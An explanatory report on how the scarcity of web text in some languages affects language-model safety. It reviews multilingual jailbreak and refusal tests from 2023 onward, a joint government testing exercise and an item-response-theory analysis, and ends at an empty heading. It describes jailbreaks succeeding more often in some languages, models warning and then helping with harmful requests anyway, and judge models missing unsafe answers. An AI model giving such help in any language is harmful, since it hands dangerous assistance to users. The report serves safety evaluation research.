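# How the language imbalance of web corpora shapes model values and safety behaviour

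## How unevenly languages appear in the text that models learn from

A large language model is a computer program trained to predict text, most of which comes from the public web. English makes up between two fifths and half of the web, depending on what is counted, although fewer than one person in five speaks it. The later training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests is also mostly in English. Researchers have therefore tested whether models are as safe in Amharic or Gujarati as in English, and whether the values in their answers lean towards those of the populations who wrote most of the text. Understanding those tests requires knowing how text gets from web pages into a model, because a language's share of the text can grow or shrink at several steps.

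### From web pages to a trained model

A web corpus is a large collection of text from crawled web pages that corpus builders have filtered for training models. To crawl the web, software follows links from page to page and saves a copy of each page. Many builders use existing crawls from Common Crawl, a non-profit foundation that publishes a new one about once a month. Common Crawl (2026) reports that its February 2026 crawl contains 2.1 billion pages from 45.5 million hosts. This is a sample of the web, and some pages appear in it more than once.

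The next step is language identification, in which a small program guesses the language of each page. Common Crawl uses CLD2, which covers 160 languages and can report up to three per page. Someone building a Gujarati dataset keeps the pages labelled Gujarati and never looks at the rest, so a wrong label is hard to fix later.

The builder then cleans and filters the text. For *Chitrakshara* (2026), a corpus of Indian languages, the team searched 95 crawls from 2013 to 2023 for Indian-language pages and removed menus, comments and other material outside the main content. This reduced the files to a tenth of their size while keeping 98% of the essential text and images. Quality filters remove pages that look low-quality, and another pass removes duplicates. Finally, the developer decides how much of each language, such as Russian or Hindi, and how much computer code to include in the mix.

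In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the model learns from this mixture to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using instructions, example answers and ratings of which answers people prefer. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests or handle them safely.

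Nobody writes such material in thousands of languages, so developers rely on cross-lingual transfer, in which a model applies what it learned in one language to another. A model that learned from English examples to refuse to help with a bomb may also refuse in Hindi, without any Hindi examples. Joshi, Santy and colleagues (2020) wrote in *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* that labelled examples in some languages may be enough for this kind of transfer, but that the model still needs large amounts of plain text in all of them.

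### Pages, sites and tokens

Common Crawl publishes the percentage of HTML pages in each crawl that have a given language as their main one. W3Techs, a company that surveys web technology, publishes the percentage of websites in each language, among the sites whose language it can determine. *The Annotation Bottleneck in Persian Text NLP* (Mortazavi, Salehi and Veisi, 2026) reports that English accounted for 40.6% of Common Crawl's pages and 49.6% of W3Techs' websites in July 2026. It also points out that neither source counts tokens.

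For some languages, the measured share of the web depends a good deal on the unit counted. Chinese accounts for 1.3% of websites in W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026), 4.99% of Common Crawl pages in *M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026), and 6.34% of tokens in *MuBench* (2025), which averaged one crawl from each year between 2022 and 2024. German's share varies much less across the same three counts (5.9%, 5.98% and 5.21%). Counts by site also depend on how a survey treats sites with versions in several languages, which OBDILCI's *WWW STATE OF MULTILINGUALISM* (2026) estimates at 15% of the web.

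The table compares six languages' shares of the web with their numbers of speakers. The speaker numbers are Ethnologue's for 2026 and include second-language speakers. The Hindi page share comes from *Chitrakshara*, which does not give the date of the crawl. The Hindi website share comes from W3Techs' *Usage of Hindi as content language broken down by site elements* (2026). The Gujarati and Amharic page shares come from Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%*, an automatically generated report that takes them from Common Crawl's statistics for August 2026.

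| Language | Speakers (millions) | Share of Common Crawl pages | Share of websites (W3Techs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1,493 | 40.58% | 49.5% |
| Hindi | 611 | about 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| German | 133 | 5.98% | 5.9% |
| Amharic | 78 | 0.0046% | not listed |
| Gujarati | 62 | 0.0127% | not listed |
| Yoruba | 53 | – | not listed |

W3Techs' list stops at 0.1%. An unreviewed, machine-generated report is a weak source, but *MuBench* gives the Gujarati figure some support. It found that Gujarati made up 0.03% of tokens, which is more than double the report's figure but still tiny. For Yoruba, the nearest count covers only news. *Infini-News* (2026), an index of Common Crawl's news archive, holds 1.36 billion articles. About 507 million are in English and between 26,000 and 42,000 are in Yoruba (0.002% to 0.003% of the total), depending on which program labelled the languages.

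Pages per speaker make the gap easier to grasp. Common Crawl's crawl of June 2026 held 2.10 billion pages. At 40.58%, English has about 852 million of them, or 0.57 for each of its speakers. At 0.0046%, Amharic has about 97,000, or one page for every 800 speakers. So English has some 460 times as many pages per speaker. Counting only native speakers widens the ratio to roughly 900, since three quarters of English speakers learned it as a second language. (The shares and the page total come from different months, so these are rough figures.)

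Hindi is perhaps the most surprising row, with more than four times as many speakers as German but about a thirtieth of the pages. People do not always write online in the language they speak at home. Burkert and colleagues give that explanation for Tagalog, which has roughly 80 million speakers in a country whose internet is largely in English.

### What makes a language low-resource

A low-resource language is one with little usable digital text, however many people speak it. The usual measure is a set of six classes from Joshi and colleagues. They classified each language by its amount of plain text, estimated from its number of Wikipedia pages, and by its number of labelled datasets (text to which people have added tags, translations or answers) in two large catalogues.

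| Class | What exists | Languages | Speakers | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | virtually no text | 2,191 | 1.0 billion | Dahalo, Warlpiri |
| 1 | some text, almost no labelled data | 222 | 1.0 billion | Fijian, Bhojpuri |
| 2 | a small set of labelled data | 19 | 300 million | Zulu, Irish |
| 3 | strong web presence, too little labelled data | 28 | 1.1 billion | Indonesian, Hebrew |
| 4 | much text, less labelled data | 18 | 1.6 billion | Russian, Dutch |
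| 5 | much of both | 7 | 2.5 billion | English, Japanese |

A language's number of speakers does not predict its class. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) lists Yoruba, with 47 million native speakers, in class 2 and Polish, with 40 million, in class 4. Tajik has more speakers than Belarusian (8.4 million against 5.1 million) but is two classes lower. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) lists Telugu, with 96 million speakers, as an example of class 1, one class below Irish. Joshi and colleagues opened their paper with Dutch and Somali, which they gave 29 and 18 million native speakers. Dutch had 2 million Wikipedia articles, while Somali had 5,500.

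These classes date from 2020, and Wikipedia is a narrow proxy for all the text in a language. *Natural language processing for African languages* (2025) proposes counting Common Crawl text instead. Classes 0 to 2 can safely be called low-resource, but the term's upper boundary is unclear. Ivanova treats Belarusian as low-resource, though it is in class 3 with Thai, which she describes as having far more language technology than Yoruba.

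### Why small languages get the wrong label

All these shares depend on a program's guess about what language a page is in, and the guesses are least accurate for the languages with the smallest shares. In *CommonLID*, Ortiz Suarez, Burchell and colleagues (2026) tested eight widely used language identifiers on 373,230 lines from Common Crawl and a related corpus, covering 109 languages and varieties. More than eighty volunteers, most of them language researchers, had annotated the text in languages they knew.

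They use the F1 score, which combines, for example, the share of lines labelled Yoruba that really are Yoruba and the share of real Yoruba lines that the program finds. A perfect score is 100. GlotLID, the identifier with the widest coverage, averaged 96.5 on clean, professionally translated sentences and 68.6 on CommonLID, counting only languages it covers. The two test sets do not contain the same languages, which may explain part of the drop. CLD2, the program behind Common Crawl's statistics, did best on the languages it covers, with 79.3. It scored 49.5 over the whole test because it cannot correctly label languages outside its list.

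Language identifiers make mistakes partly because of the text they were trained on. For most small languages, the only available training text is religious, mostly Bible translations, so a program that has seen Yoruba or Manx only in scripture has little basis for recognising it on a shopping page. Web text is also messy. GlotLID labelled a list of football clubs from an English page as Banjar, a language of Borneo, and a Spanish advertisement for a pepper mill as Finnish. Common Crawl's *CommonLID* (2026), a blog post on the project, describes an English footnote about Nigerian states that was labelled as Dagbani, a language of Ghana.

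Language identification errors matter more for languages with little text. The two programs used to identify languages in *Infini-News* differ by about 15,500 articles in their Yoruba counts, in an archive with half a billion English articles. If the program with the higher count had mistaken one English article in 33,000 for Yoruba, that would explain the whole difference. This error rate would be too low to notice among the English articles, but a third of the articles labelled Yoruba would be in English.

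Language identifiers probably perform worse in practice than CommonLID suggests. To find text for the volunteers, the team had to pick pages that existing identifiers had already recognised, so the test excludes text that all of them miss. Some volunteers had almost nothing to mark up. The human labels seem reliable, though only 12.9% of lines had more than one annotator. On those lines, annotators truly disagreed about 2.3% of the time, often over which kind of Arabic it was.

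### Three imbalances and what they can explain

It is common to speak of "the" language imbalance of training data. There are at least three, and they need not match.

Common Crawl and W3Techs measure the web itself, but a pretraining mixture can look quite different because developers filter and sample the text. *Apertus* (2025), the report on an openly documented Swiss model, gives one example. The developers drew on FineWeb-2, a corpus of non-English web text in which Russian makes up 13.3% of documents and Standard Arabic 1.3%. For twenty large languages, including Russian, they kept only the 10% or 33% of documents with the highest quality scores. They sampled at random from all other languages, including Korean.

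Post-training data resembles the web even less, since people or models write much of it specifically for training. For example, Mortazavi and colleagues found that Persian is among the twenty or so most common languages on the web, with 72.9 billion tokens in one corpus alone, but is still short of preference data, the ratings used in post-training. Hugging Face, the main public library of datasets for AI, provides rougher evidence. *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026) reports that English-only datasets make up 57.4% of the library's volume, while English accounts for 42.1% of Common Crawl pages. Spanish accounts for 4.4% of the pages and 0.2% of the dataset volume. These figures don't measure post-training data directly, because Hugging Face holds material for every stage of training and a further 35% of its volume is multilingual.

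Common Crawl publishes the language shares of every crawl, and open projects such as Apertus publish counts for their web data. The companies behind the leading closed models generally do not break down their pretraining data by language, and breakdowns of post-training data are even rarer. Burkert and colleagues, who tested 53 models, used Common Crawl shares as a proxy for the language mix of the models' training data.

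Differences in a model's behaviour between languages are hard to interpret. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request in English but answers it in Yoruba. Its pretraining data may have contained too little Yoruba for it to recognise the request as harmful, either because the web had too little or because filters removed it. Or the model may understand the request, but its safety training contained no Yoruba and the refusals it learned in English did not transfer. A poor translation of the test question could produce the same result.

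Correlations across many languages also cannot separate the effect of pretraining data from that of later training. Burkert and colleagues found that translation quality closely follows the logarithm of a language's Common Crawl share (a correlation of 0.86), but the languages with the most pages are mostly also the ones that get special post-training and testing from the big laboratories. A few languages are exceptions. Korean and Arabic have smaller page shares (0.84% and 0.65%) than Czech and Indonesian (1.15% and 1.10%), but according to Burkert and colleagues, Korean and Arabic get this special attention while Czech and Indonesian do not. Comparing such languages helps a little, but a firmer answer requires an experiment that changes one stage of training and keeps the rest fixed, for instance by giving the same pretrained model its safety training with and without Yoruba examples.

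## Tests of refusals in many languages, from 2023 to a joint government exercise

In 2023 several research teams published tests of how reliably models refuse harmful requests in different languages. Researchers usually translate a set of harmful requests, send every version to the same model and compare the unsafe-response rates, which are the shares of requests that the model answers harmfully. A language's safety gap is its unsafe-response rate minus the English rate. All of these tests use finished models, so they measure the gap but don't show what causes it.

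### The first measurements, in 2023

Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, built a test called MultiJail, which other researchers have since rerun on newer models. It starts from 315 English requests covering 18 kinds of harm, including weapons and substance abuse. Native speakers translated these into nine languages, making 3,150 prompts including the English originals. The team called a language high-resource if it made up more than 1% of Common Crawl, medium-resource if it made up between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource if it made up less than 0.1%.

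They gave the prompts to the June 2023 versions of ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) and GPT-4. GPT-4 also served as the judge model, which grades the answers. It labelled an English translation of each answer as safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant).

| Language | Group | ChatGPT, unsafe | GPT-4, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | – | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| Chinese | high | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| Italian | high | 2.9% | 2.5% |
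| Vietnamese | high | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Arabic | medium | 6.0% | 3.5% |
| Korean | medium | 9.8% | 3.8% |
| Thai | medium | 18.1% | 5.1% |
| Bengali | low | 28.3% | 12.7% |
| Swahili | low | 7.9% | 6.3% |
| Javanese | low | 8.6% | 11.4% |

For ChatGPT, the averages rise from 4.3% in the high-resource group to 11.3% in the medium-resource group and 14.9% in the low-resource group. For GPT-4 they are 3.6%, 4.1% and 10.2%. Deng and colleagues conclude that speakers of low-resource languages are about three times as likely to encounter harmful answers as speakers of high-resource ones. But three languages per group is a small sample, and ChatGPT's result depends heavily on Bengali. Without it, ChatGPT's low-resource average drops to 8.3%, which is below its medium-resource average. GPT-4's low-resource average remains higher than its medium-resource one when Bengali is excluded (8.9% against 4.1%).

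The team also combined the prompts with a text designed to defeat safeguards. ChatGPT then gave harmful answers to 72% of the English requests and 81% of the others, with hardly any difference between the three groups. So the amount of text in a language seems to matter most when the safeguards are otherwise working.

A model can have a low unsafe-response rate because it cannot follow the questions. Meta's Llama 2 answered only 1.3% of the Bengali requests harmfully, but 41% of its Bengali answers were invalid.

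In *All Languages Matter*, Wang, Tu and colleagues (2023) tested the same version of ChatGPT and three other models on a different prompt set, XSafety. It has 2,800 prompts in each of ten widely spoken languages, mostly taken from a Chinese benchmark. ChatGPT's rate of unsafe responses was 1.0% in English and averaged 15.9% in the other languages. Bengali again had the highest rate, at 37.4%. That result is probably reliable, because the two teams used different prompts and judge models.

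In the other languages, ChatGPT's rate follows web share less closely. German has far more web pages than Arabic, yet the rate was higher in German (14.7%) than in Arabic (9.2%). Grading errors may explain part of this. Wang and colleagues used ChatGPT as the judge model, and human annotators found 11.5% of its verdicts wrong. GPT-4 was a less accurate judge. In 100 cases where the two models disagreed, the annotators sided with ChatGPT 76 times, mostly because GPT-4 had called safe answers unsafe. GPT-4's verdicts had closely matched human ones in MultiJail's pilot, so a judge model's accuracy may depend on the set of prompts.

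In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4*, Yong, Menghini and Bach (2023) found that GPT-4 complied with under 1% of harmful requests in English. It complied with 79% in at least one of four low-resource languages, though with no more than 53% in any one of them.

There was little follow-up. Yong, Ermis and colleagues (2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety papers from 2020 to 2024 and found that even major languages other than English got very little attention. Checking the answers properly requires people who can read them, and a group of governments could supply such readers.

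### The joint exercise

Singapore's AI Safety Institute, a government body that tests AI models, led a joint exercise with institutes and offices from Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom. They had their first results by February 2025. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) give the full account in *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise*.

The partners tested Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), two open-weight models, which anyone can download. The published results label them Model A and Model B without identifying which is which. One officially supports many languages and the other only English.

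The full test set has 699 prompts: 251 jailbreaks (attempts to get a model to break its rules), 148 prompts on privacy, and 100 each on intellectual property, violent crime and non-violent crime. Some of the prompts are harmless questions. A third model graded the answers, then people who knew the language checked the grades and overruled any they disagreed with.

Vij and colleagues report an acceptability rate, the share of answers that are relevant and do not enable harm. A model can give an acceptable answer without refusing, for instance by offering a legal alternative. Acceptability averaged 85.1% for Model A and 73.7% for Model B. In every language, the rate exceeded 80% for Model A and 60% for Model B, and was within roughly 10 to 15% of the English rate.

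Vij and colleagues describe safeguards in other languages as lagging "slightly" behind English, which understates the gap. A model with 90% acceptability in English and 78% in another language gives unacceptable answers more than twice as often in the second. The averages also hide a good deal of variation, as the teams' findings for each language show.

| Language | Judge model and humans disagreed | Findings on acceptability |
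|---|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% | Jailbreaks succeeded 64% of the time with one model (English: 26%) and 33% with the other (English: 23%) |
| Telugu | 15.0% | Inconsistent; many answers harmless only because they were off the point |
| Mandarin | 10.6% | Worse than English; 65% and 67% acceptable on jailbreaking |
| Farsi | 8.9% | 21 of 496 answers unacceptable where the English one was acceptable |
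| French | 8.3% | About 1 point from English overall, but 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaking |
| Korean | 6.7% | 98 jailbreaks worked only in Korean, 29 only in English |
| Kiswahili | 5% or less | The two models up to 31 points apart |
| Malay | 5% or less | Generally weaker than English |
| Cantonese | 5% or less | No significant difference from English |
| English | 5% or less | Behind other languages on privacy |

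Jailbreaking was the weakest category in all languages, and intellectual property was the strongest in most. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably. French results on jailbreaking ranged from 20% to above 90%, depending on the type of attack.

On privacy prompts, by contrast, English acceptability was below that of the best other language, by about 8 points for Model A and about 14 points for Model B. With 148 privacy prompts and the best score picked from nine languages, chance could explain the 8-point gap, but less easily the 14-point gap.

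The scores are not fully comparable across languages. The Cantonese team translated only 148 of the 699 prompts and the Farsi team 248, and neither set included jailbreaking prompts, the category where the other languages did worst. That omission may explain why the Cantonese results matched the English ones.

### What the annotators saw in the answers

In many languages, the models gave a warning and then helped anyway. One told a French-speaking user that removing a shop's anti-theft tag without permission is illegal, then listed ways to do it. In Malay, models sometimes refused and then immediately carried out the request.

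Some Farsi failures were subtler, with one bad detail in an otherwise sound answer. When a prompt asked what to do about a neighbour who makes unlicensed firearms, the English answer advised avoiding contact and reporting him. The Farsi answer was similar but suggested talking to him directly.

The models also often answered in the wrong language. One replied entirely in English to half of the Cantonese prompts and in Mandarin to another 42%. More than 75% of one model's answers to Telugu prompts were in English. Malay answers drifted into Indonesian and occasionally Japanese. This makes the scores harder to interpret, because much of what annotators graded as a model's behaviour "in Telugu" was English text. Switching to English may have made the models look better than they would have in Telugu, or worse if the switch is a sign that they had misunderstood the request.

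Gibberish was most common in Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili. Asked in Telugu whether a man in Yokohama was someone's father, a model invented a film career for him, then added several English sentences about where an American actress lives. The Telugu annotator said that many answers counted as harmless only because they had nothing to do with the question. MultiJail had the same problem with Llama 2 but kept invalid answers in a separate column. The joint exercise added a "not applicable" label for such cases partway through, and Vij and colleagues say that future tests need finer labels.

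Refusals varied across languages in form as well as in number. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, where a blunt no is impolite, the models tended to avoid one. A typical English refusal began by saying that the model could not help, whereas a typical Farsi one explained before declining, or simply offered a lawful alternative. The Canadian team, which handled Farsi, suggests that the models learned local norms of politeness from their training data.

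Politeness may be part of the explanation, but it doesn't account for everything the team saw. When asked about denying girls an education, a model condemned the idea in English, but in Farsi it said that girls could benefit from education and disagreed only weakly. Weak transfer of English safety training would produce the same soft answers, and the exercise doesn't show which explanation is correct.

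### Where the judge model and the humans disagreed

Most tests of this size rely on a judge model because human graders are slow and expensive, but a judge model can miss many unacceptable answers. In the Japanese test, which used 400 prompts about crime, privacy and intellectual property, human annotators rejected 81 of one model's answers. The judge model rejected only 41, all of them among the 81. For the other model, the humans rejected 30 answers and the judge 11. The unacceptable shares were therefore about 10% and 3% according to the judge, compared with 20% and 7.5% according to the annotators.

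The most common cause of disagreement was a response that gave a warning and then helped anyway, because the judge model often treated the warning as enough. For example, one prompt asked whether a lock of a named person's hair would be enough for a DNA test. The tested model explained what the test needs and recommended consulting a lawyer. The judge accepted this as factual and suitably cautious, but the human annotator rejected it because the level of detail encouraged the plan.

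The judge also had trouble recognising indirect refusals. In Farsi, it recognised refusals only at the start of an answer. In Japanese, humans counted 152 of one model's answers as refusals, and the judge caught 67 of them.

The judge's disagreement with humans ranged from under 5% in four languages to 18.9% in Japanese. This uneven leniency could distort the ranking of languages, whereas uniform leniency would not. The errors also did not follow the amount of text available. The first official summary, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), singled out Telugu and Farsi as languages where human review exposed errors, and pointed to their scarce training data. In the full results, disagreement was highest in Japanese, which has far more text than either, and Kiswahili had some of the lowest.

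Part of the reason may be that each language had its own annotators, some of whom were probably stricter than others. The French team reports 3% disagreement with the judge on whether answers were acceptable and 8% on whether most of them were refusals, so the 8.3% in the overall figures may mix two different questions. The annotators could also see the judge's verdict while they worked. If this swayed them, it most likely pulled them towards agreement, which would mean the true disagreement rates are higher.

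### How much weight the exercise can bear

The prompts are the weakest part. Most teams translated them fairly literally, often by machine with a native speaker correcting the result, and small wording choices changed what a prompt meant. The Malay version of an English prompt about forging handwriting was about copying it. A model that helps with the Malay version looks less safe than it is, because the request is milder.

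The translation rules required teams to leave personal names and many technical terms unchanged, which produced prompts that mixed two languages. This is especially awkward in Farsi, which is written from right to left. Some Telugu prompts had been translated from Japanese to English and then to Telugu, so any mistakes in the first translation carried over.

*LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies and found that translated English tests do a poor job of covering harms rooted in a particular culture. In one case it cites, a model told Hausa speakers that toxic local products were safe for people, an error that no English test would have covered.

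The opposite also happens. A prompt about reproducing T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* does not test copyright in Canada, where the poem has been free to use since 2016. Localized prompts, which native speakers rewrite to fit local usage and circumstances, avoid both problems, but the requests then differ across languages, which makes the comparison with English less exact.

Few people graded the answers. Farsi and Telugu had one annotator each, and Korean had four, who often disagreed with one another and sometimes with their own earlier verdicts. Vij and colleagues attribute over 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the answers, which leaves up to a fifth that come from the graders.

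The results also rest on a single run per language. The organisers found repeat runs in English and Japanese consistent enough, but the setup still seems to matter. Japan ran its own tests in a slightly different computing environment, with automated grading, and found that jailbreaks succeeded against one model 64% of the time. That would make about 36% of its responses acceptable, compared with about 50% for the weakest model in Japanese in the main results. For the jailbreaking prompts, the organisers also combined the developer's instructions and the user's text in one message, which real products usually keep separate. Combining them makes it harder for a model to determine which to follow, so the jailbreaking scores may understate the models' safety in every language.

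Finally, both models were already available by early 2025, and neither represents the leading closed models of late 2026, so the acceptability rates are out of date. The findings about judge models and translated prompts should stay useful longer, since they concern testing methods that are still common. The network of institutes turned next to AI agents, in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *International Joint Testing Exercise* (2025).

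### Testing for the most severe risks

Most of the prompts in these tests concern everyday crime and misconduct. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) describes what a multilingual test should look like for weapons of mass destruction and serious cyberattacks. The Forum is an industry body of leading AI developers. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

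The brief acknowledges that safety training rarely takes place in languages other than English, and that where it does, it covers a handful of high-resource ones. It gives no figures for this and reports no tests of its own.

The Forum wants tests to measure uplift, meaning how much further a person gets with the model than without it. Counting refusals doesn't measure this. A Telugu speaker's starting point is what they could find by searching in Telugu, so each language needs its own baseline. An answer that would be low-risk elsewhere could also really help an attacker in a country that barely controls access to biological materials.

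Many of the other recommendations address faults that the joint exercise exposed. Native speakers should write the prompts from scratch. Testers should check a judge model against humans in each language before relying on it. They should report results by language and type of harm rather than as one overall score, and include how often the graders disagreed. They should also test the model and the product separately, because the product may have extra filters that work better in some languages than in others.

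No one can test 7,000 languages in full, so the brief proposes three tiers, with thorough testing for priority languages, basic testing for more languages, and a minimum safety standard for low-resource ones. It recommends wider coverage for jailbreaking, since an attacker can pick whichever language works. In MultiJail, GPT-4's unsafe-response rate averaged 6% over the nine languages other than English, which is the more useful figure for ordinary users. But 27% of the requests got an unsafe answer in at least one language, and that is closer to the success rate a determined attacker could expect.

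Developers are under some pressure to run multilingual evaluations. *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All for All* (Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues, 2026) describes the non-binding commitments to do so that AI companies made in New Delhi in February 2026.

Staffing is likely to be harder than agreeing on the method. A test of biological risk in Telugu needs biology experts who are fluent in Telugu. The joint exercise, which involved no secret material, had one Telugu annotator. Export controls may also limit who can see the prompts, and dangerous details could leak through any translator or translation service that handles them. The Forum suggests that AI safety institutes recruit the experts and provide secure facilities.

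## Why safeguards fail in some languages: 61 model configurations compared

A model may give unsafe responses more often in Javanese than in English because its safeguards are weaker in Javanese, because Javanese is harder for every model, or because a few badly translated requests account for most of the difference. Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, used a statistical method from educational testing to separate these causes. They too tested finished models, so they cannot tell which stage of training caused a failure, but they can estimate how much of it comes from the model, the language or the particular prompt.

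### How item response theory works

Two pupils who both score 70% are not equally good if one of them sat a harder exam. Item response theory accounts for this by estimating every pupil's ability and every question's difficulty together, from the record of who got which question right. A question that even strong pupils miss gets a high difficulty estimate, and a pupil who gets such questions right gets a high ability estimate. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, so the chance of a right answer depends on the ability minus the difficulty, and is 50% when the two are equal.

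In the Stanford team's version, the models are the pupils, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe answer is a right one. The formula for the chance of a safe answer is:

P(safe) = σ( α × [ (θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ) ] )

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% for 0, 88% for 2 and 12% for −2. The other terms are:

| Symbol | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
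| θ | model robustness | how reliably this model answers safely in general |
| δ | the model's deficit in a language | how far this model's robustness shifts in this language (negative if it is less safe there) |
| β | prompt hardness | how hard it is to answer this request safely in English |
| γ | language difficulty | how much harder the language makes every request, for every model |
| τ | prompt-specific gap | how much harder this one request is in this language than β and γ predict |
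| α | discrimination | how sharply this request separates robust models from weak ones |

English is the reference language, so δ, γ and τ are all zero there.

In this example with invented numbers, a model has a robustness of 0.9, and a request has a hardness of −1.5 and a discrimination of 1. In English the difference is 0.9 − (−1.5) = 2.4, which gives a 92% chance of a safe answer. Translating the request into a language with a difficulty of 0.4, where this request has a gap of 0.8, lowers the difference to 1.2 and the chance to 77%. If the model also has a deficit of 0.5 in that language, the chance falls to 67%.

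These percentages depend heavily on discrimination, which averaged 2.72 on the real test. At that value, the same language difficulty and prompt gap would lower the chance only from 99.9% to 96%.

If a language's γ went up by 1 and every τ in that language went down by 1, the formula's predictions would stay the same, so the answers alone are not enough to separate the language's difficulty from the prompts'. Exam boards comparing two years' papers have a similar problem, which they can solve by repeating some questions. Zhang and colleagues picked 40 "anchor" prompts whose difficulty seemed to change least between languages and kept the gaps for those prompts close to zero. They also used a statistical assumption that shrinks the other gaps towards zero unless the data strongly support them.

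The team checked the anchors on simulated data, where they knew which prompts had gaps. With a realistic mix of gaps, between 2.5% and 27% of the chosen anchors were wrong, depending on how many prompts had gaps. In the worst case they tried, half of the prompts had gaps, all in the same direction, and the method did worse than picking anchors at random. The real gaps go in both directions (59% positive and 41% negative), so the 2.5% to 27% range is the better guide, but the team estimated that mix using the anchors.

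The robustness estimates are the most dependable. When the team split the data in half and fitted each half separately, the two sets of robustness estimates had a correlation of 0.995, compared with 0.904 for the prompt gaps. When the team used a language other than English as the reference, only about 55 of the 100 prompts with the largest gaps stayed in the top 100 on average.

### The models and the grading

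The team used MultiJail, a set of 315 requests in ten languages that Deng and colleagues built in 2023. They tested 16 models from five developers, most of them small or fast versions such as GPT-4o mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. They ran each model with up to four sampling settings, which control how randomly it picks each token, for a total of 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times, producing 1.9 million answers.

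GPT-5.2 graded the answers from 1 (step-by-step help) to 5 (a clear refusal), and scores of 4 and 5 counted as safe. Two members of the team also graded 300 answers, mostly using Google Translate for those not in English. They agreed with GPT-5.2 on whether an answer was safe 93% and 97% of the time.

As the judge, GPT-5.2 may have been a little lenient towards other GPT models. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 regraded answers from three configurations, GPT-4o mini's unsafe-response rate rose from 6.6% to 9.7%, a larger proportional increase than for Grok or DeepSeek. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, GPT-4o mini's rate rose again while the other two rates fell. Small differences between model families are therefore unreliable. Comparisons between languages within a family are more reliable, unless the judge's leniency also varies by language.

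### The configurations that were least safe in English

The rates in this table cover all ten languages together.

| Family | Models | Configurations | Unsafe-response rate | Configurations least safe in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 2 | 5 | 2.3–4.4% | 2 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 4 | 2.9–3.0% | 4 |
| GPT | 3 | 12 | 4.2–6.6% | 0 |
| Gemini | 6 | 24 | 3.5–11.8% | 0 |
| Grok | 4 | 16 | 5.3–28.1% | 16 |

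Newer models were not always safer. In both the Claude and Gemini families, the oldest model tested had the lowest rate and the newest had the highest.

Of the 61 configurations, 22 gave unsafe answers most often in English, although the 2023 tests suggested that rates would be highest in low-resource languages. GPT models still fit that earlier pattern, often with their highest rates in Swahili or Javanese. Grok's rate of unsafe answers across its 16 configurations was 22.0% in English, 15.4% in Javanese, 14.7% in Swahili and 12.3% in Bengali, which had been ChatGPT's worst language in 2023. Most of the gap between English and the other languages comes from the eight Grok configurations that answer without reasoning first. Their rate was 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali, compared with 10.0% and 6.8% for the eight that do reason.

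A model can be safer in Bengali than in English and still be unsafe in Bengali. Even in their best language, Grok's non-reasoning configurations had a rate of 18.8%, more than four times the highest overall rate of any Claude configuration. Their average robustness was −0.36, compared with 0.92 for all configurations. In the invented example above, a model with a robustness of −0.36 would answer safely in English 76% of the time instead of 92%.

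English was also the least safe language on average across all 61 configurations, and Grok contributed a lot to this. Its extra unsafe answers in English raise the English average by about 2 percentage points relative to Javanese, Swahili and Bengali. That is a large amount, given that no configuration outside the Grok family had an overall rate of unsafe answers above 12%.

### How much independent evidence there is

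Of the 61 configurations, 22 (36%) were least safe in English, but many of the 61 are nearly copies of one another. Two settings of the same model differed in robustness by 0.044 on average, while settings of different models with similar unsafe-response rates differed by 0.465. When Zhang and colleagues counted each model once, 6 of 16 (38%) were least safe in English. The proportion barely changes, but these six models come from only three developers. Four are Grok models, which are two releases with reasoning on and off. The others are DeepSeek's only model and one of the two Claude models.

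DeepSeek's and Claude's results are also fragile. At an unsafe-response rate of 3%, a model fails on the equivalent of nine or ten of the 315 prompts in each language, so a different result on one or two prompts could change which language has the highest rate.

The team repeated the analysis on XSafety, the other large prompt set from 2023, using 3,080 prompts in ten languages and collecting one answer to each. Technical errors left them without results for eight Gemini configurations. Of the remaining 53, 22 were least safe in English, the same number as on MultiJail. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the result is not specific to MultiJail.

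But the 22 configurations that were least safe in English on XSafety were not the same 22 as on MultiJail. Eight Grok configurations dropped out and eight GPT configurations took their place, although the MultiJail group had included no GPT configurations. So the second test supports the claim that English is not always the safest language, but it weakens the idea that doing worst in English is a fixed trait of certain families. GPT's results may have changed because XSafety doesn't include Swahili or Javanese, the languages in which GPT models tended to do worst, which left fewer languages that could do worse than English.

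The choice of languages limits the finding on MultiJail too. Even Javanese and Swahili are not in the lowest of Joshi and colleagues' six classes, and MultiJail does not include Amharic, Gujarati or Yoruba. The results therefore do not show that a model that is safer in Bengali than in English would also be safer in Yoruba.

### Did the models understand the requests?

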